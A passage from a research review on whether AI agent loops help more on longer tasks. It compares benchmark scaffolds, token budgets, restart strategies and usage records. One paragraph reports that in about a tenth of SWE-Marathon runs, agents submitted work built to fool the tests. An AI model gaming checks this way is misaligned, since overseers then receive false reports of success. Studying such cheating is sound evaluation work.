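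Gundlach and colleagues mostly compare scaffolds with a single baseline, the leaderboard's generalist agent, in which the model takes every action by writing Python code. They point out that many scaffolds would look far better against a baseline without tools. The data include no single-call baseline, so even a 100-fold saving is no evidence for or against loop gain. Gundlach and colleagues also don't sort tasks by how long they take humans, so the effect of task length remains open.

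### Why some effects are small and others large

Weak baselines account for many of the largest gaps. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists results on software bugs for the leaderboard's generalist agent and SWE-agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 34% with the generalist agent and 68% with SWE-agent, while GPT-5 scored 12% and 46%. GPT-5 solved about two-thirds of SWE-bench Verified with the much simpler mini-SWE-agent. The leaderboard uses a smaller selection of those bugs and may use other settings, but GPT-5's 12% still suggests that the generalist agent is poorly suited to this work. Differences in success are mostly small when every scaffold is at least a competent loop with a working command line, as in the studies by METR, Dan and colleagues, and Vats and Golev.

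The effects of tools and leaked information can also be mistaken for an effect of the loop. ReAct used a different browser, which may explain part of its deficit on GAIA. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* describes a more serious case, in which a scaffold for a customer-service benchmark had built-in examples that included data from the test. The researchers discovered this only by inspecting the logs and had to exclude the scaffold's results.

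Small samples can produce large gaps by chance. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score on another set of customer-service tasks by 27 points. The set had 15 tasks, so the gap is a difference of four tasks, and the paper estimates that running each task only once adds about 13 points of noise.

Which scaffold suits a given model is harder to predict. In METR's preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe. One explanation for the CORE-Bench results is that developers tune their models to their own scaffolds. That would account for GPT-5.4's 44-point advantage in Codex, but not for Opus 4.6's better result in CORE-Agent or for METR's results, in which the developers' scaffolds had no advantage.

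The scaffold's effect does not reliably shrink as models get stronger. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, reports that GPT-4o scored between 23% and 39% on software bugs depending on the scaffold, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73% and 78%. However, the narrower range combines two models, and the top GPT-4o score comes from Agentless, a fixed pipeline. Starace found a similar narrowing at GAIA's Level 1 after dropping the spoiled runs, with gaps between scaffolds of 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. At Level 2 the gaps were 26, 22 and 28. Opus scored at least 80% in every scaffold at Level 1, which left little room to improve, so the narrowing there may be another ceiling effect.

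The type of task also matters. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how consistently different scaffolds rank models, on a scale where 1 is full agreement. It estimates 0.15 for Online Mind2Web, a test of website navigation, and 0.85 for the hard version of CORE-Bench, though both estimates are quite uncertain. Models can keep the same order across scaffolds even when their scores change a lot. More depends on the scaffold in website navigation, because it determines how the model sees a page and what it can click. In coding, the command line already gives an agent a flexible way to read files, run tests and fix mistakes.

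These scaffold effects complicate any test of how loop gain varies with task length. On CORE-Bench's 39 corrected tasks, replacing CORE-Agent with Codex would raise GPT-5.4's measured loop gain by 44 points, while replacing it with Claude Code would lower Opus 4.6's by 8 points. If a study's longer tasks also involve more websites, or hit a scaffold's time limit more often, the choice of scaffold could create or hide a trend with length. A study can check whether the trend holds across scaffolds by running each model in at least two competent ones, with the same tools and generous limits.

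## Test suites sorted by human time and the effect of larger budgets

METR's tasks range from one second to 30 hours of human time, but they can't show by themselves whether agent loops matter more on longer work, because METR ran its shortest tasks in a different configuration from the rest. Experiments with token budgets avoid that problem by keeping the model and the loop the same and changing how long the loop may run.

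### Where METR's suite changes configuration

The suite that Kwa and colleagues used in 2025 combined three groups of tasks.

| | Single-step tasks | General tasks | Research engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 66 | 97 | 7 |
| Human time | 1 to 30 seconds | 1 minute to 30 hours | 8 hours |
| Example | Pick the file most likely to hold a password | Fix the input files of a molecular simulation | Write a faster program for a graphics chip |
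| Source of the times | METR staff, using a custom timing app | Mostly contractors, in the agents' own environment | A fixed limit |
| How models ran | One prompt with a few worked examples | Agent loop | Agent loop |

In the two longer groups, most models used a basic scaffold with Python and a command line. Each model issued one command, read the output and chose the next. Kwa and colleagues used more elaborate scaffolds for o1 and its preview version, which struggled to act as agents in the basic scaffold.

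The interaction test described earlier can't be run on these data, because every task under a minute ran without the loop and every longer task ran with it. No regression on them can therefore separate the effect of the loop from the effect of length.

Kwa and colleagues report a jump in success rate between tasks under a minute and those over a minute, which their smooth curve does not capture. The jump does not isolate loop gain, because several other things also change at this boundary between the groups. Even if they didn't, it would measure loop gain only on one-minute tasks.

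Single-step and longer tasks were timed differently. For single-step tasks, the time excluded the general instructions and ended when the person chose an answer. Contractors' times on longer tasks include much more overhead. Kwa and colleagues watched 50 recordings and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent 25% to 75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit. A "ten-minute" task may therefore contain as little as two and a half minutes of real work, which would make it easier than its label suggests.

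The single-step tasks were also easier to get right because some were multiple-choice questions with a 25% chance of a correct guess, and because METR dropped any single-step task that more than one person had failed.

GPT-3 wrote its commands in the wrong format even after a reminder, and it scored zero on all the longer tasks. GPT-2 couldn't read enough text to use the scaffold, so Kwa and colleagues gave it zeros without running it. For these oldest models, the step from tasks that take seconds to tasks that take minutes was partly a test of whether they could operate a loop. The suite also has few tasks between about 15 seconds and four minutes, so there is little data near that boundary.

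Running the longer tasks in a single call would fill the gap, but not every task allows it. One 56-minute task is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, using example files that reveal the rules. A researcher could paste those files into a prompt. In another task, the model has to work out a hidden function by making queries, and without them it would have nothing to reason from. Excluding tasks like the second would leave out those that most need a loop, but a study that included them would find large gains on them simply because a single call cannot do them.

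### Longer tasks in 2026

By early 2026, the suite was becoming too easy for the best models. Most of its tasks took contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *february 2026 progress report* (2026). In November, Kinniment and colleagues published updated METR measurements. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that should take people far longer than the original ones, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

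The update also includes open-ended tasks that require judgment, where results were weaker. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An agent can revise an evaluation design many times, but a poor design doesn't produce an error message as a failing program does.

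Tests of loop gain will need longer tasks as models improve. If a future model had a 24-hour time horizon with the loop, and the loop multiplied the horizon by six as in the earlier worked example, the gain would peak on tasks of about 10 hours. On tasks under an hour, the model would usually succeed even without the loop, so a comparison would show little gain. Adding longer tasks doesn't by itself show how much the loop contributes, because a time horizon still describes a model working in a loop.

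MLE-bench sorts its 75 machine-learning tasks into tiers by how long they would take an expert: under two hours, two to ten hours, and over ten hours. Comparing scaffolds across these tiers could show whether some ways of organising repeated work suit longer tasks better than others. Measuring loop gain would require one of the scaffolds to answer without any feedback, but *EdgeBench* groups MLE-bench with benchmarks in which agents improve their work through repeated attempts.

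### Horizons at 2.5 and 50 million tokens

If repeated action makes long tasks possible, cutting a run short should hurt long tasks most. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured this on capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent exploits a security flaw to find a hidden piece of text. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports 80% time horizons, the length of task, in human time, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models, this horizon was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. Another recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

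A sevenfold longer horizon doesn't show that larger budgets help more on long tasks, because a benefit that is the same in log-odds at every task length could also produce it. With the slope from the earlier example, a uniform benefit that moved the 80% horizon from 2 hours to 14 would raise success by 6 points on half-hour tasks (from 93% to 99%), 16 points on two-hour tasks and 37 points on 14-hour tasks.

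AISI has more direct evidence from the number of tokens that tasks require. For each of 211 METR software tasks and 78 of its own cyber tasks, AISI found the successful run that used the fewest tokens, among all the agents it had data for. The tokens in that run rose roughly in proportion to human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person 60 times as long needs about 18 to 60 times as many tokens. A fixed token budget therefore runs out first on the longest tasks, while agents can still make a full attempt at shorter ones.

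This supports the weak form of the claim better than the horizons do, because it doesn't depend on where success rates level off. The exact relationship is less certain. Agents succeed more often on short tasks, so the smallest budget recorded for a success on a short task is usually the lowest from a larger number of successful runs. That alone would make short tasks appear to need smaller budgets and make the relationship look steeper. AISI also finds wide variation around the trend, and expects that the minimum budget may fall as models improve.

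The relationship also suggests that tokens are only part of what limits agents. If they were the only limit, raising the budget 20-fold, from 2.5 to 50 million tokens, would make the longest task an agent could complete 20 to 70 times longer. The measured horizon grew about sevenfold, so many of the longer tasks probably remained too hard for other reasons.

The 80% horizon of 14 hours is uncertain because it depends on a handful of long tasks. In an earlier analysis, AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and without the 2.5-million cap, success was too high to calculate horizons at all. The later study fits a statistical curve that can handle such high scores.

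A clearer example is "The Last Ones", a much longer exercise that simulates a 32-step network attack. AISI estimates it would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

Most of the tokens in budgets this large come from rereading, not writing. In a simple loop, the model rereads everything so far at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens to the context, 100 steps use about 5 million tokens and 200 steps use about 20 million. Scaffolds reduce this by summarising or dropping old material, but rereading still accounts for most of the tokens. In *SWE-Marathon*, a 2026 test of very long software projects, the models wrote only about 0.5% of all tokens.

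AISI notes that a larger token budget rarely changed the results of earlier models, because many of them lost track of their progress or failed to recover from mistakes. Newer models gain more from a larger budget. For models released over the past year, the best horizons grow about 60% faster when AISI measures them at 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million. So a test with a small fixed budget may increasingly hide any advantage a loop has on long tasks.

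### A larger budget can help without a loop

AISI's researchers also tested six models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, comparing each benchmark's usual token budget with a larger one (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*). The scaffold was a simple loop that let the model submit an answer, revise it and submit again. When the context grew too long, the model replaced its earlier turns with a summary.

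| Benchmark | Tools | Usual budget, tokens | Larger budget, tokens | Average gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | Yes | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | No | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Yes | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software changes) | Yes | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
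| HealthBench (medical questions) | No | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Budgets can still matter on the two software benchmarks, despite the small gains there. Their usual budgets are already large, and AISI reports that going from 1 to 10 million tokens raised performance on them by about 25%. The FrontierMath figure is very uncertain because the test used only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

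Humanity's Last Exam is the most useful case for interpreting budget gains because it shows that a model can benefit from a larger budget without learning anything from an environment. The models had no tools, files or web pages. In half of the runs, the model received only a message that its answer had been saved, yet success still rose by 8.3 points with a larger budget. The gain was 15.5 points in runs where the software reported whether each answer was right.

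Some of the gain without feedback comes from having more guesses, because McFadyen and colleagues let a model submit up to 999 times and counted a question as solved if any submission was correct. When they counted only the first or last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks. The fall was largest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Scores didn't fall on SWE-Bench Pro, where models tended to keep a correct solution.

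Telling models whether their answers were right increased the gain from resubmitting more on some benchmarks than on others. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. The difference was smaller on SWE-Bench Pro, where resubmitting added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without it, perhaps because models could run code and find some of their own mistakes. On the other three benchmarks, the effect of feedback was not statistically significant.

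Budget gain is the improvement from a short loop to a long one, while loop gain is the improvement from no loop to a loop. Suppose a larger budget raises an agent's success rate from 40% to 60%, and also raises the success rate of single calls from 20% to 35% because the model can reason longer or write more drafts. The agent's budget gain is 20 points, but the loop gain rises by only 5 points, from 20 to 25. Measuring both would require running the same tasks with and without a loop at each budget. AISI's cyber study varies only the budget, and an agent with 2.5 million tokens can already take many steps.

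### Continued work or fresh attempts

An agent can also use a larger budget to make repeated attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. An agent that solves a task 30% of the time in 2.5 million tokens would have a 99.9% chance of solving it at least once in 20 attempts, which together use the same 50 million tokens as one long run. Something still has to recognise the successful attempt, which is easy when the goal is to find a hidden piece of text but difficult when it is to produce a sound research plan.

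Restarting doesn't help with a task that no attempt can finish within its budget. Twelve separate runs of 2.5 million tokens use as many tokens as one run of 30 million, but none of them could have completed The Last Ones. Longer tasks are more likely to exceed a small budget, so the advantage of continuing over restarting should grow as tasks get longer.

Results across benchmarks fit this pattern only loosely. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting the budget into several independent attempts worked best on HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam, and worst on benchmarks where the model's changes to its environment persist. But these benchmarks differ in subject and tools as well as in how long they take people, so length may not be the reason.

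*EdgeBench* examines the same question on much longer tasks. Its 134 tasks include scientific analysis, software, optimisation and mathematical proofs, and took experts an average of 57 hours each, according to recorded estimates. Agents can test their own work freely and submit it to a separate judge for a score. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 had 12 hours for each of 17 tasks, either in one continuous run or in six two-hour runs that each started from scratch, with only the best result counting. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 points out of 100 and the restarts 36.1.

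Both methods used an agent loop, so the 6.9-point difference measures the benefit of keeping files, notes and earlier feedback for longer than two hours, not loop gain. Part of that benefit comes from setting up the work once instead of six times. The experiment used one model and a small share of the tasks, but it is the most direct evidence that continued work can beat repeated sampling on long tasks.

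In one recorded run, GPT-5.5 had to reconstruct a published analysis of gravitational waves. It made 224 submissions in 12 hours, but only 27 raised its best score by at least a tenth of a point. The biggest jump came in the fifth hour, after feedback on separate parts of the analysis showed that its model of the source was the main weakness. An agent that restarted every two hours would have lost the results that led to this jump.

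Returns to continued work still diminish quickly. Across all 134 tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 39.0 after two hours, 45.7 after four and 51.3 after twelve. The last two hours added only 0.4 points. *EdgeBench* fits the average score after t hours with

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

Here S_max is the score the curve approaches, t_mid is the time when it reaches half of S_max, and β controls how quickly it rises. On this curve, each doubling of working time adds the same amount to the log-odds of S/S_max. The fit is very close, but the score is the best result so far, so it can't fall even if the agent's later work gets worse. The averages also combine tasks of different lengths, so they don't show whether the extra hours helped more on the longer ones.

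Newer models make better use of feedback. *EdgeBench* selected 18 tasks on which models' first submissions scored about the same, at around 7 points. Over two hours, GPT-5.5 (released in April 2026) improved its score by roughly eight times as much as GPT-5-Codex (released in September 2025). Because the first scores were similar, it is less likely that the newer models improved more because they knew more at the start. Improvement after the first submission is a better measure of what feedback adds than the final score, but it is still imperfect because the agent has already explored and tested its work before first submitting.

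A larger context window helped, but its advantage did not grow over the run. With a million tokens of context instead of 200,000, Opus 4.8 scored 5.8 points higher after two hours and 4.4 points higher after 12 hours. If lost information were the main problem in long runs, the gap should have widened. Files and summaries may have preserved most of what the agent needed.

Continued work helped agents less in a test based on a programming contest. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 each made five 24-hour attempts at an optimisation problem from a two-week contest held in 2022. Both improved rapidly in the first few hours and then levelled off, while the best human contestants kept improving for days and finished well ahead.

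Such runs can be compared with repeated sampling. If all attempts are independent and equally likely to do well, the best of k attempts beats the best of m with probability k/(k + m), so twice as many attempts should win two times in three. By the end of the 24 hours, extra time was helping the agents less than this formula predicts. This suggests fresh attempts would have been a better use of the last hours, although the runs covered only one problem and the comparison uses the formula, not actual restarts.

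### Projects that take people weeks

Agents still fail most of their runs on the longest tasks with human time estimates. In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave agents 20 software projects that experts estimated would take 40 to 400 hours, such as building a C compiler or rewriting the Kubernetes server-management system in another programming language. They ran 13 combinations of model and scaffold five times on each project, with time limits of 2 to 10 hours. No combination succeeded in more than 30% of its runs.

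In *SWE-Marathon*, runs that used more tokens did not succeed more often. Desai and colleagues ranked the runs on each project by tokens used, then combined the rankings. The fifth of runs that used the fewest tokens succeeded 11.3% of the time, compared with 8.3% for the fifth that used the most. This doesn't contradict AISI's finding that larger budgets help, because AISI set the budget, while in *SWE-Marathon* the tokens used depended on how the run was going. An agent that finds a good solution early can stop, while one that is stuck keeps using tokens. On one project, failed runs used about four times as many tokens as successful ones.

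The ranking also mixes agents. GPT-5.5 used a median of 0.4 million tokens per run in a simple open-source scaffold and 4.8 million in Codex. The runs with the most tokens may therefore come disproportionately from particular scaffolds, regardless of how working longer affects results.

The reasons for failure suggest that more time would help some runs and be wasted on others. Of 526 failures that Desai and colleagues analysed, 165 were timeouts, 219 ended with software that didn't work, and in 40 the agent stopped too early. Some agents got stuck in repetition, including one that took the same action 877 times in a row. Nearly all failures showed signs of weak testing. In many of these cases the agent could have run more checks, so having a loop was not enough.

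Long runs also give agents more time to look for ways to pass the tests without doing the task. In 10.2% of all runs, the agent submitted work designed to fool the tests, and the benchmark's checks caught every case that the researchers identified. A test suite with weaker checks could count such runs as successes. If agents cheat more on long tasks, these false successes would make the loop look more useful on those tasks than it is.

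All 13 combinations use agent loops, but their results still limit how large the loop gain can be. A loop can't add more percentage points than its own success rate, so the gain on these projects is at most 30 points, even if a single call would always fail. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained 49 points from a search loop on BrowseComp questions, which take people hours instead of weeks. Loop gain in percentage points may therefore be smaller on the longest tasks than on tasks of a few hours, even if these projects are impossible without a loop.

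A single model call might complete some of these projects. A rewrite of Kubernetes would not fit in one answer, but a program that decompresses Zstandard files might. *SWE-Marathon* scores that program with 43 automatic comparisons. Trying it in a single call, with enough tokens for long reasoning and several drafts, would be a cheap test of whether a project that takes an expert at least 40 hours needs a loop.

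## Task length and success in records of real work

A task that takes a person many hours may produce only a page of text. A training manager might spend a week designing a leadership programme, but the design fits in a few hundred words, which a model can write in one answer. Studies of ordinary jobs include many such tasks, which agent benchmarks tend to leave out, so these studies offer a different check on whether long tasks need an agent loop.

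### One answer each to thousands of work tasks

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers rate model answers to 12,078 short work scenarios. The scenarios represent 6,648 tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. GPT-5 wrote the scenarios, each up to about 150 words long, and then checked that each one contained all the necessary information and could be completed using only text.

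Five of 41 models answered each scenario. Every model received the same prompt and had a 700-word limit. Mertens and colleagues mention no tools or second round, so each answer came from a single call, although some models reason before they answer.

The raters had at least six months' experience of the job, and nobody told them that AI had written the answers. They scored each answer from 1 to 9, where 7 or more means that a manager would accept it without edits. They also estimated how long the task would take a person, with a median of 2.75 hours. The fitted curve is

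log-odds(accepted) = 1.02 − 0.27 · log₁₀ t

where t is human time in minutes. Each tenfold increase in task length lowers the log-odds by only 0.27. Mertens and colleagues put the same drop at 1.08 in METR's data. For a single model in those data it is closer to 2, since the 0.6 per doubling in the earlier worked example comes to about 2.0 per tenfold increase. The lower figure probably comes from pooling strong and weak models, which flattens a curve. Pooling doesn't explain the flat curve for work tasks, because the researchers also fitted each model separately and found few that were much steeper.

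A second fit covers only the leading models of each period and adds a term for release date. The two sets of coefficients give these acceptance rates:

| Human time | All 41 models | Leading models, August 2025 | Most a loop could add to the leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 70% | 78% | 22 points |
| 1.5 hours | 62% | 71% | 29 points |
| 10 hours | 57% | 66% | 34 points |
| 24 hours | 54% | 63% | 37 points |

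On tasks that would take a person ten hours, a single call to a leading model was good enough about two times in three, so not all of these tasks need a loop. Mertens and colleagues also found that newer models succeeded more often than older ones by a similar amount at every task length, so models were getting better at long tasks of this kind without a loop.

The strong form of the claim could still be true here, because nobody ran the same scenarios with a loop, but the loop would have to fix failures in an odd pattern. If it fixed one failure in three at every task length, it would add 7 points on five-minute tasks and 12 on day-long ones. To add almost nothing on five-minute tasks and a great deal on day-long ones, it would have to fix hardly any of the failures on short tasks and most of those on long tasks.

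At least some failures on short tasks look fixable. In one five-minute task, a waiter has to write three bills by hand, with a half-price starter split between two of them. One model charged $6 on each of those two bills instead of $3. Rechecking the arithmetic could have caught the error.

### Why the curve might be so flat

The flat curve depends heavily on which tasks Mertens and colleagues included. They used GPT-4 to drop tasks on which a language model would save a worker 10% of the time or less. They also required every scenario to be self-contained, which they acknowledge excludes work that involves opening files, using software or going back and forth with other people. Their data therefore leaves out much of the work that most needs a loop. METR's definition of a long task favours work in which each step depends on the last, so its tasks leave out much of the work that can be done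 without one.

The model's answer may also cover only part of the job. In a one-week example, the model gets the number of employees, the budget, the staff turnover and the union constraints in the prompt, and has to describe a nine-month training programme. A person would probably spend some of that week collecting those facts and talking to managers. A four-hour example calls for a presentation of 10 to 12 slides, but the model can write only the text. If raters accept a page of text as a week's work, long tasks will look easier than they are.

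Random errors in the time estimates could also flatten the curve. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the typical estimate would have to be off by a factor of 5.5 to turn a slope like METR's into theirs. They consider an error that large implausible, but their calculation doesn't cover a systematic mismatch between the time estimate and what the model had to produce.

The difference in subject matter does not by itself explain the gap either. For computer and mathematical jobs alone, the drop per tenfold increase was 0.29, almost the same as for all jobs together. Unlike in METR's software tasks, the model gets everything in the prompt and can finish in one answer.

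### Professional work with files

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark, includes the files that go with its tasks. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. The 220 public tasks have a median length of 5 hours. Their average length is about 7 hours in one of the paper's calculations and 9.5 in another.

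Two-thirds of the tasks come with at least one reference file, and at least three-quarters ask for no more than one output file. That file may be a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a design drawing, which a model has to build with code.

Patwardhan and colleagues call the tasks "one-shot", meaning that the user makes one request, with full context, and answers no questions. The model can still do a lot before it replies. OpenAI's models could search the web and run code, and the researchers ran Claude through its own app so that it could create files.

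Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking firm, counted the turns in its own runs of GDPval tasks. GPT-6 Astra took 24 turns per task, GPT-5.6 Sol took 45, and Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 each took 60. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 used about 160 million tokens on the 220 tasks, or roughly 730,000 per task (Artificial Analysis, *Opus 4.6 Takes Lead in Agentic Real-World Knowledge Tasks*, 2026). These runs were agent loops, so high scores in them are not evidence that a model can do hours of professional work in a single call.

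The scores have risen quickly. In 2025, expert graders rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than a professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. In updated results, the top model reached roughly 74%. Patwardhan and colleagues found that win rates were highest on tasks of up to two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer, even though the models could use tools throughout.

These win rates are not comparable with the acceptance rates of Mertens and colleagues, because a model can lose to an experienced professional and still produce something usable. When other experts reviewed the work on which GPT-5 had lost, they rated it bad or catastrophic only about 29% of the time. GPT-5's lower score on GDPval does not show that tools or loops made it worse.

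Patwardhan and colleagues also tried to improve GPT-5's results with a new prompt, which instructed it to turn each document into images, look at every page, fix any faults and run the checks again. The share of runs in which the model inspected its work this way rose from 15% to 97%. The share of PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and the win rate rose by 5 percentage points. They also improved the scaffold by letting the model fetch web pages and having GPT-5 pick the best of four attempts.

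The 5 points come from better use of feedback that was already available, so they aren't loop gain. At least the public tasks with no reference files and a plain text deliverable would allow a comparison with a single call.

### Why the same gain is worth more on a long task

GDPval also suggests why agents might seem more useful on long tasks even if loop gain were the same at every length. Patwardhan and colleagues consider a worker who tries the model once, reviews the result and does the task by hand if it isn't good enough. The expected time is

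T = M + R + (1 − w) · H

where M is the model's working time, R is the time to review its work, w is the chance that the work is good enough, and H is the time the task takes by hand. For GPT-5, H averages 404 minutes, R is 109 and w is 39%. With about 4.5 minutes for M, the expected time is 360 minutes, a saving of 11%.

Each extra percentage point of success saves 1% of H, which is 4 minutes on the average GDPval task and 18 seconds on a half-hour task. The 5 points gained from the better prompt would save about 20 minutes on the average GDPval task and 90 seconds on the half-hour task. Workers who judge agents by time saved could therefore see a strong trend with task length even when there is no such trend in success rates.

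### Success and task length in Claude's usage records

Mertens and Patwardhan gave models tasks that researchers had approved. Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, instead sampled what people asked Claude to do during a week in November 2025. They took a million conversations from the chat app and a million records from the API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. To protect privacy, Claude itself estimated how long each task would take a person and whether the task had succeeded.

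| | API | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| What one record contains | One prompt and one response | A whole conversation |
| Average human time | 1.7 hours | 3.1 hours |
| Average success | 49% | 67% |
| Human time at which success reaches 50% | 3.5 hours | About 19 hours |
| Share of computer and mathematical tasks | 52% | 36% |

In the API records, success falls from around 60% on tasks of under an hour to roughly 45% on tasks of five hours or more, or about 3 points per hour. In chat, it falls much more slowly, by about 1 point per hour if the fitted line passes near the chat averages in the table. The 19-hour figure for chat comes from extending that line beyond the data and is much less certain than the 3.5-hour figure for the API.

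The gap between the two lines widens as tasks get longer, but it doesn't measure how much an agent loop helps. Appel and colleagues suggest that conversation breaks a complex task into smaller steps and lets the user correct mistakes along the way. That fits the idea that feedback matters more on long tasks, but the feedback in a chat comes from a person who knows what the result should look like, and an autonomous agent doesn't have that help.

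The API data doesn't cleanly represent single calls either, because requests aren't linked to earlier ones and a record may come from the middle of a longer session. In its March report on Claude usage, Anthropic (2026) notes that Claude Code splits coding work into smaller API calls, which the analysis then treats as separate tasks. One step of a successful agent run could therefore look like a single call that left the job unfinished.

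Users also choose which tasks to give the model. Suppose a model can do 30 out of every 100 five-hour tasks, and users can partly tell which ones. They give it 27 of those 30 and only 18 of the other 70, so the records contain 27 successes in 45 attempts, or 60%. On ten-minute tasks, where little is lost if the model fails, they give it everything and it succeeds 75% of the time. In the records, success falls by 15 percentage points from the short tasks to the long ones, but it would fall by 45 if users gave the model every task. Appel and colleagues point out that selection probably differs between the two products, because API customers look for work they can automate and chat users look for work that benefits from revision. If chat users are choosier about long tasks, that alone could make their recorded success rate fall less steeply with task length.

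The measurements also have problems. Claude might judge a confused exchange to be both a long task and a failed one, which would make success appear to fall with task length even if length had no effect. A full conversation gives Claude more evidence of success or failure, such as a user's thanks or complaint, than a single response does. Appel and colleagues compared Claude's ratings with a human researcher's on a small set of transcripts and sought only directional accuracy.

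Appel and colleagues fitted the curves to averages for each type of O*NET task rather than to individual requests. "Debugging" can mean correcting one line or reorganising a whole program, and averaging the two hides any effect of length within that type. Fitting to averages may also explain why API success averages 49% at an average length of 1.7 hours, where the fitted line is above 50%. Common tasks such as fixing software dominate the overall average, but they may have no more weight in the curve than rare ones.

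METR's 50% horizon for Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models in use at the time, was about 2 hours in an agent loop. The API curve, based mostly on isolated responses, reaches 50% at 3.5 hours. This difference doesn't show that Claude is better at long tasks without the loop, because the tasks are different, users chose the API tasks, and Claude's assessment of its own work is probably more lenient than METR's automatic tests.

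### The same output from chat and from an agent

In its June report, Anthropic (2026) compares how people produce the same kinds of output in different products. One group of sessions comes from Claude Code, which runs in an agent loop. The other combines ordinary chat with Cowork, which people also use for long agentic tasks, so the second group also includes some agent loops.

Blog posts and articles show the difference most clearly. The requests are similar in both groups, but the median chat or Cowork conversation that produces a post or article has 13 rounds of exchange, while the median Claude Code session has a single human prompt. A blog post fits in one answer, so people using chat evidently wanted revisions and supplied the feedback themselves.

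Claude also rated, from 1 to 5, how much each user had left it to decide. Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average, and about two-thirds of that difference came from people delegating more of the same kind of task. The gap was still 0.26 points among sessions that used Sonnet models.

These figures measure delegation, not success, and even with success rates it would be hard to tell how much the loop helped. Opus models, Anthropic's more capable line, handled 54% of Claude Code sessions and 10% of other sessions. People also delegate most on outputs that use the most tokens, such as apps and websites, so larger jobs tend to get more autonomy to begin with. In the March data, people who had signed up at least six months earlier also succeeded 3 to 5 percentage points more often than newer users, even on the same narrow types of task.

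The blog posts suggest that, for many office tasks, the realistic alternative to an agent is a person steering a chat rather than a single model call. If the agent's post is only as good as the one that took 13 rounds of chat, success rates will show no gain, even though the user wrote one prompt instead of 13.

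## Messiness, domain mix and errors in human times

A task that takes a person eight hours usually differs from a five-minute task in more than length. Its goal may be less clear, it may come from a different field, and its recorded time may be less accurate. Any of these differences could make loop gain appear to rise with task length when length has no effect, or hide a real rise.

### Sixteen kinds of mess

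Kwa and colleagues tried to measure how far their tasks differ from real work. They listed 16 yes-or-no factors they expected to be common in real work and to matter for agents. Two contractors and a researcher labelled all the tasks except the single-step ones. A task's messiness score is the number of factors it has.

Kwa and colleagues did not examine which factors make a loop more useful. The grouping below is only a guess from their definitions.

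| Probable effect on loop gain | Factors |
|---|---|
| Higher, because the task requires acting or observing along the way | The agent must find information it could not know in advance; the environment changes by itself; several processes need coordination in real time; the agent must modify itself or its tools; the agent must improve its own general abilities |
| Lower, because feedback is scarce or mistakes are costly | A resource, such as a number of guesses, can run out; the starting state is hard to restore; an early mistake can be permanent; it is hard to tell what caused an effect; there is no ready-made way to check an answer |
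| Unclear | The task comes from real life; the scoring is not fully automatic; the result must meet unstated practical needs; the scoring rules are partly hidden; opponents exploit weak play; an unusual constraint makes the task harder |

If the factors do pull in opposite directions, the total score could be unrelated to loop gain even though several factors affect it strongly.

METR's tasks are fairly tidy, with an average messiness score of 3.2 and none above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Among tasks of equal length, each extra point lowered the average success rate by about 8 percentage points. This penalty may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked factors that they thought would trouble the models of the time. All of these runs used an agent loop, so we can't tell whether messiness would lower the success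 rate of a single call more or less.

Messiness did not slow progress on tasks under an hour. Success rates rose by 40 points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the tidier group. The gain from agent loops may not have risen equally in the two groups, since single calls may also have improved by different amounts.

A small experiment by Kwa and colleagues shows that mess can slow people down but help an agent. The task was to find a fact in a folder of documents. In the messier version, the researchers replaced the file and folder names with meaningless ones and told the solver less about where to look. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. The original question mentioned an "AR report", and o1 often searched for that exact phrase, failed to find it because the file had a slightly different name, and guessed. Without the misleading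 name, it searched more widely.

### When the long tasks are also the messy ones

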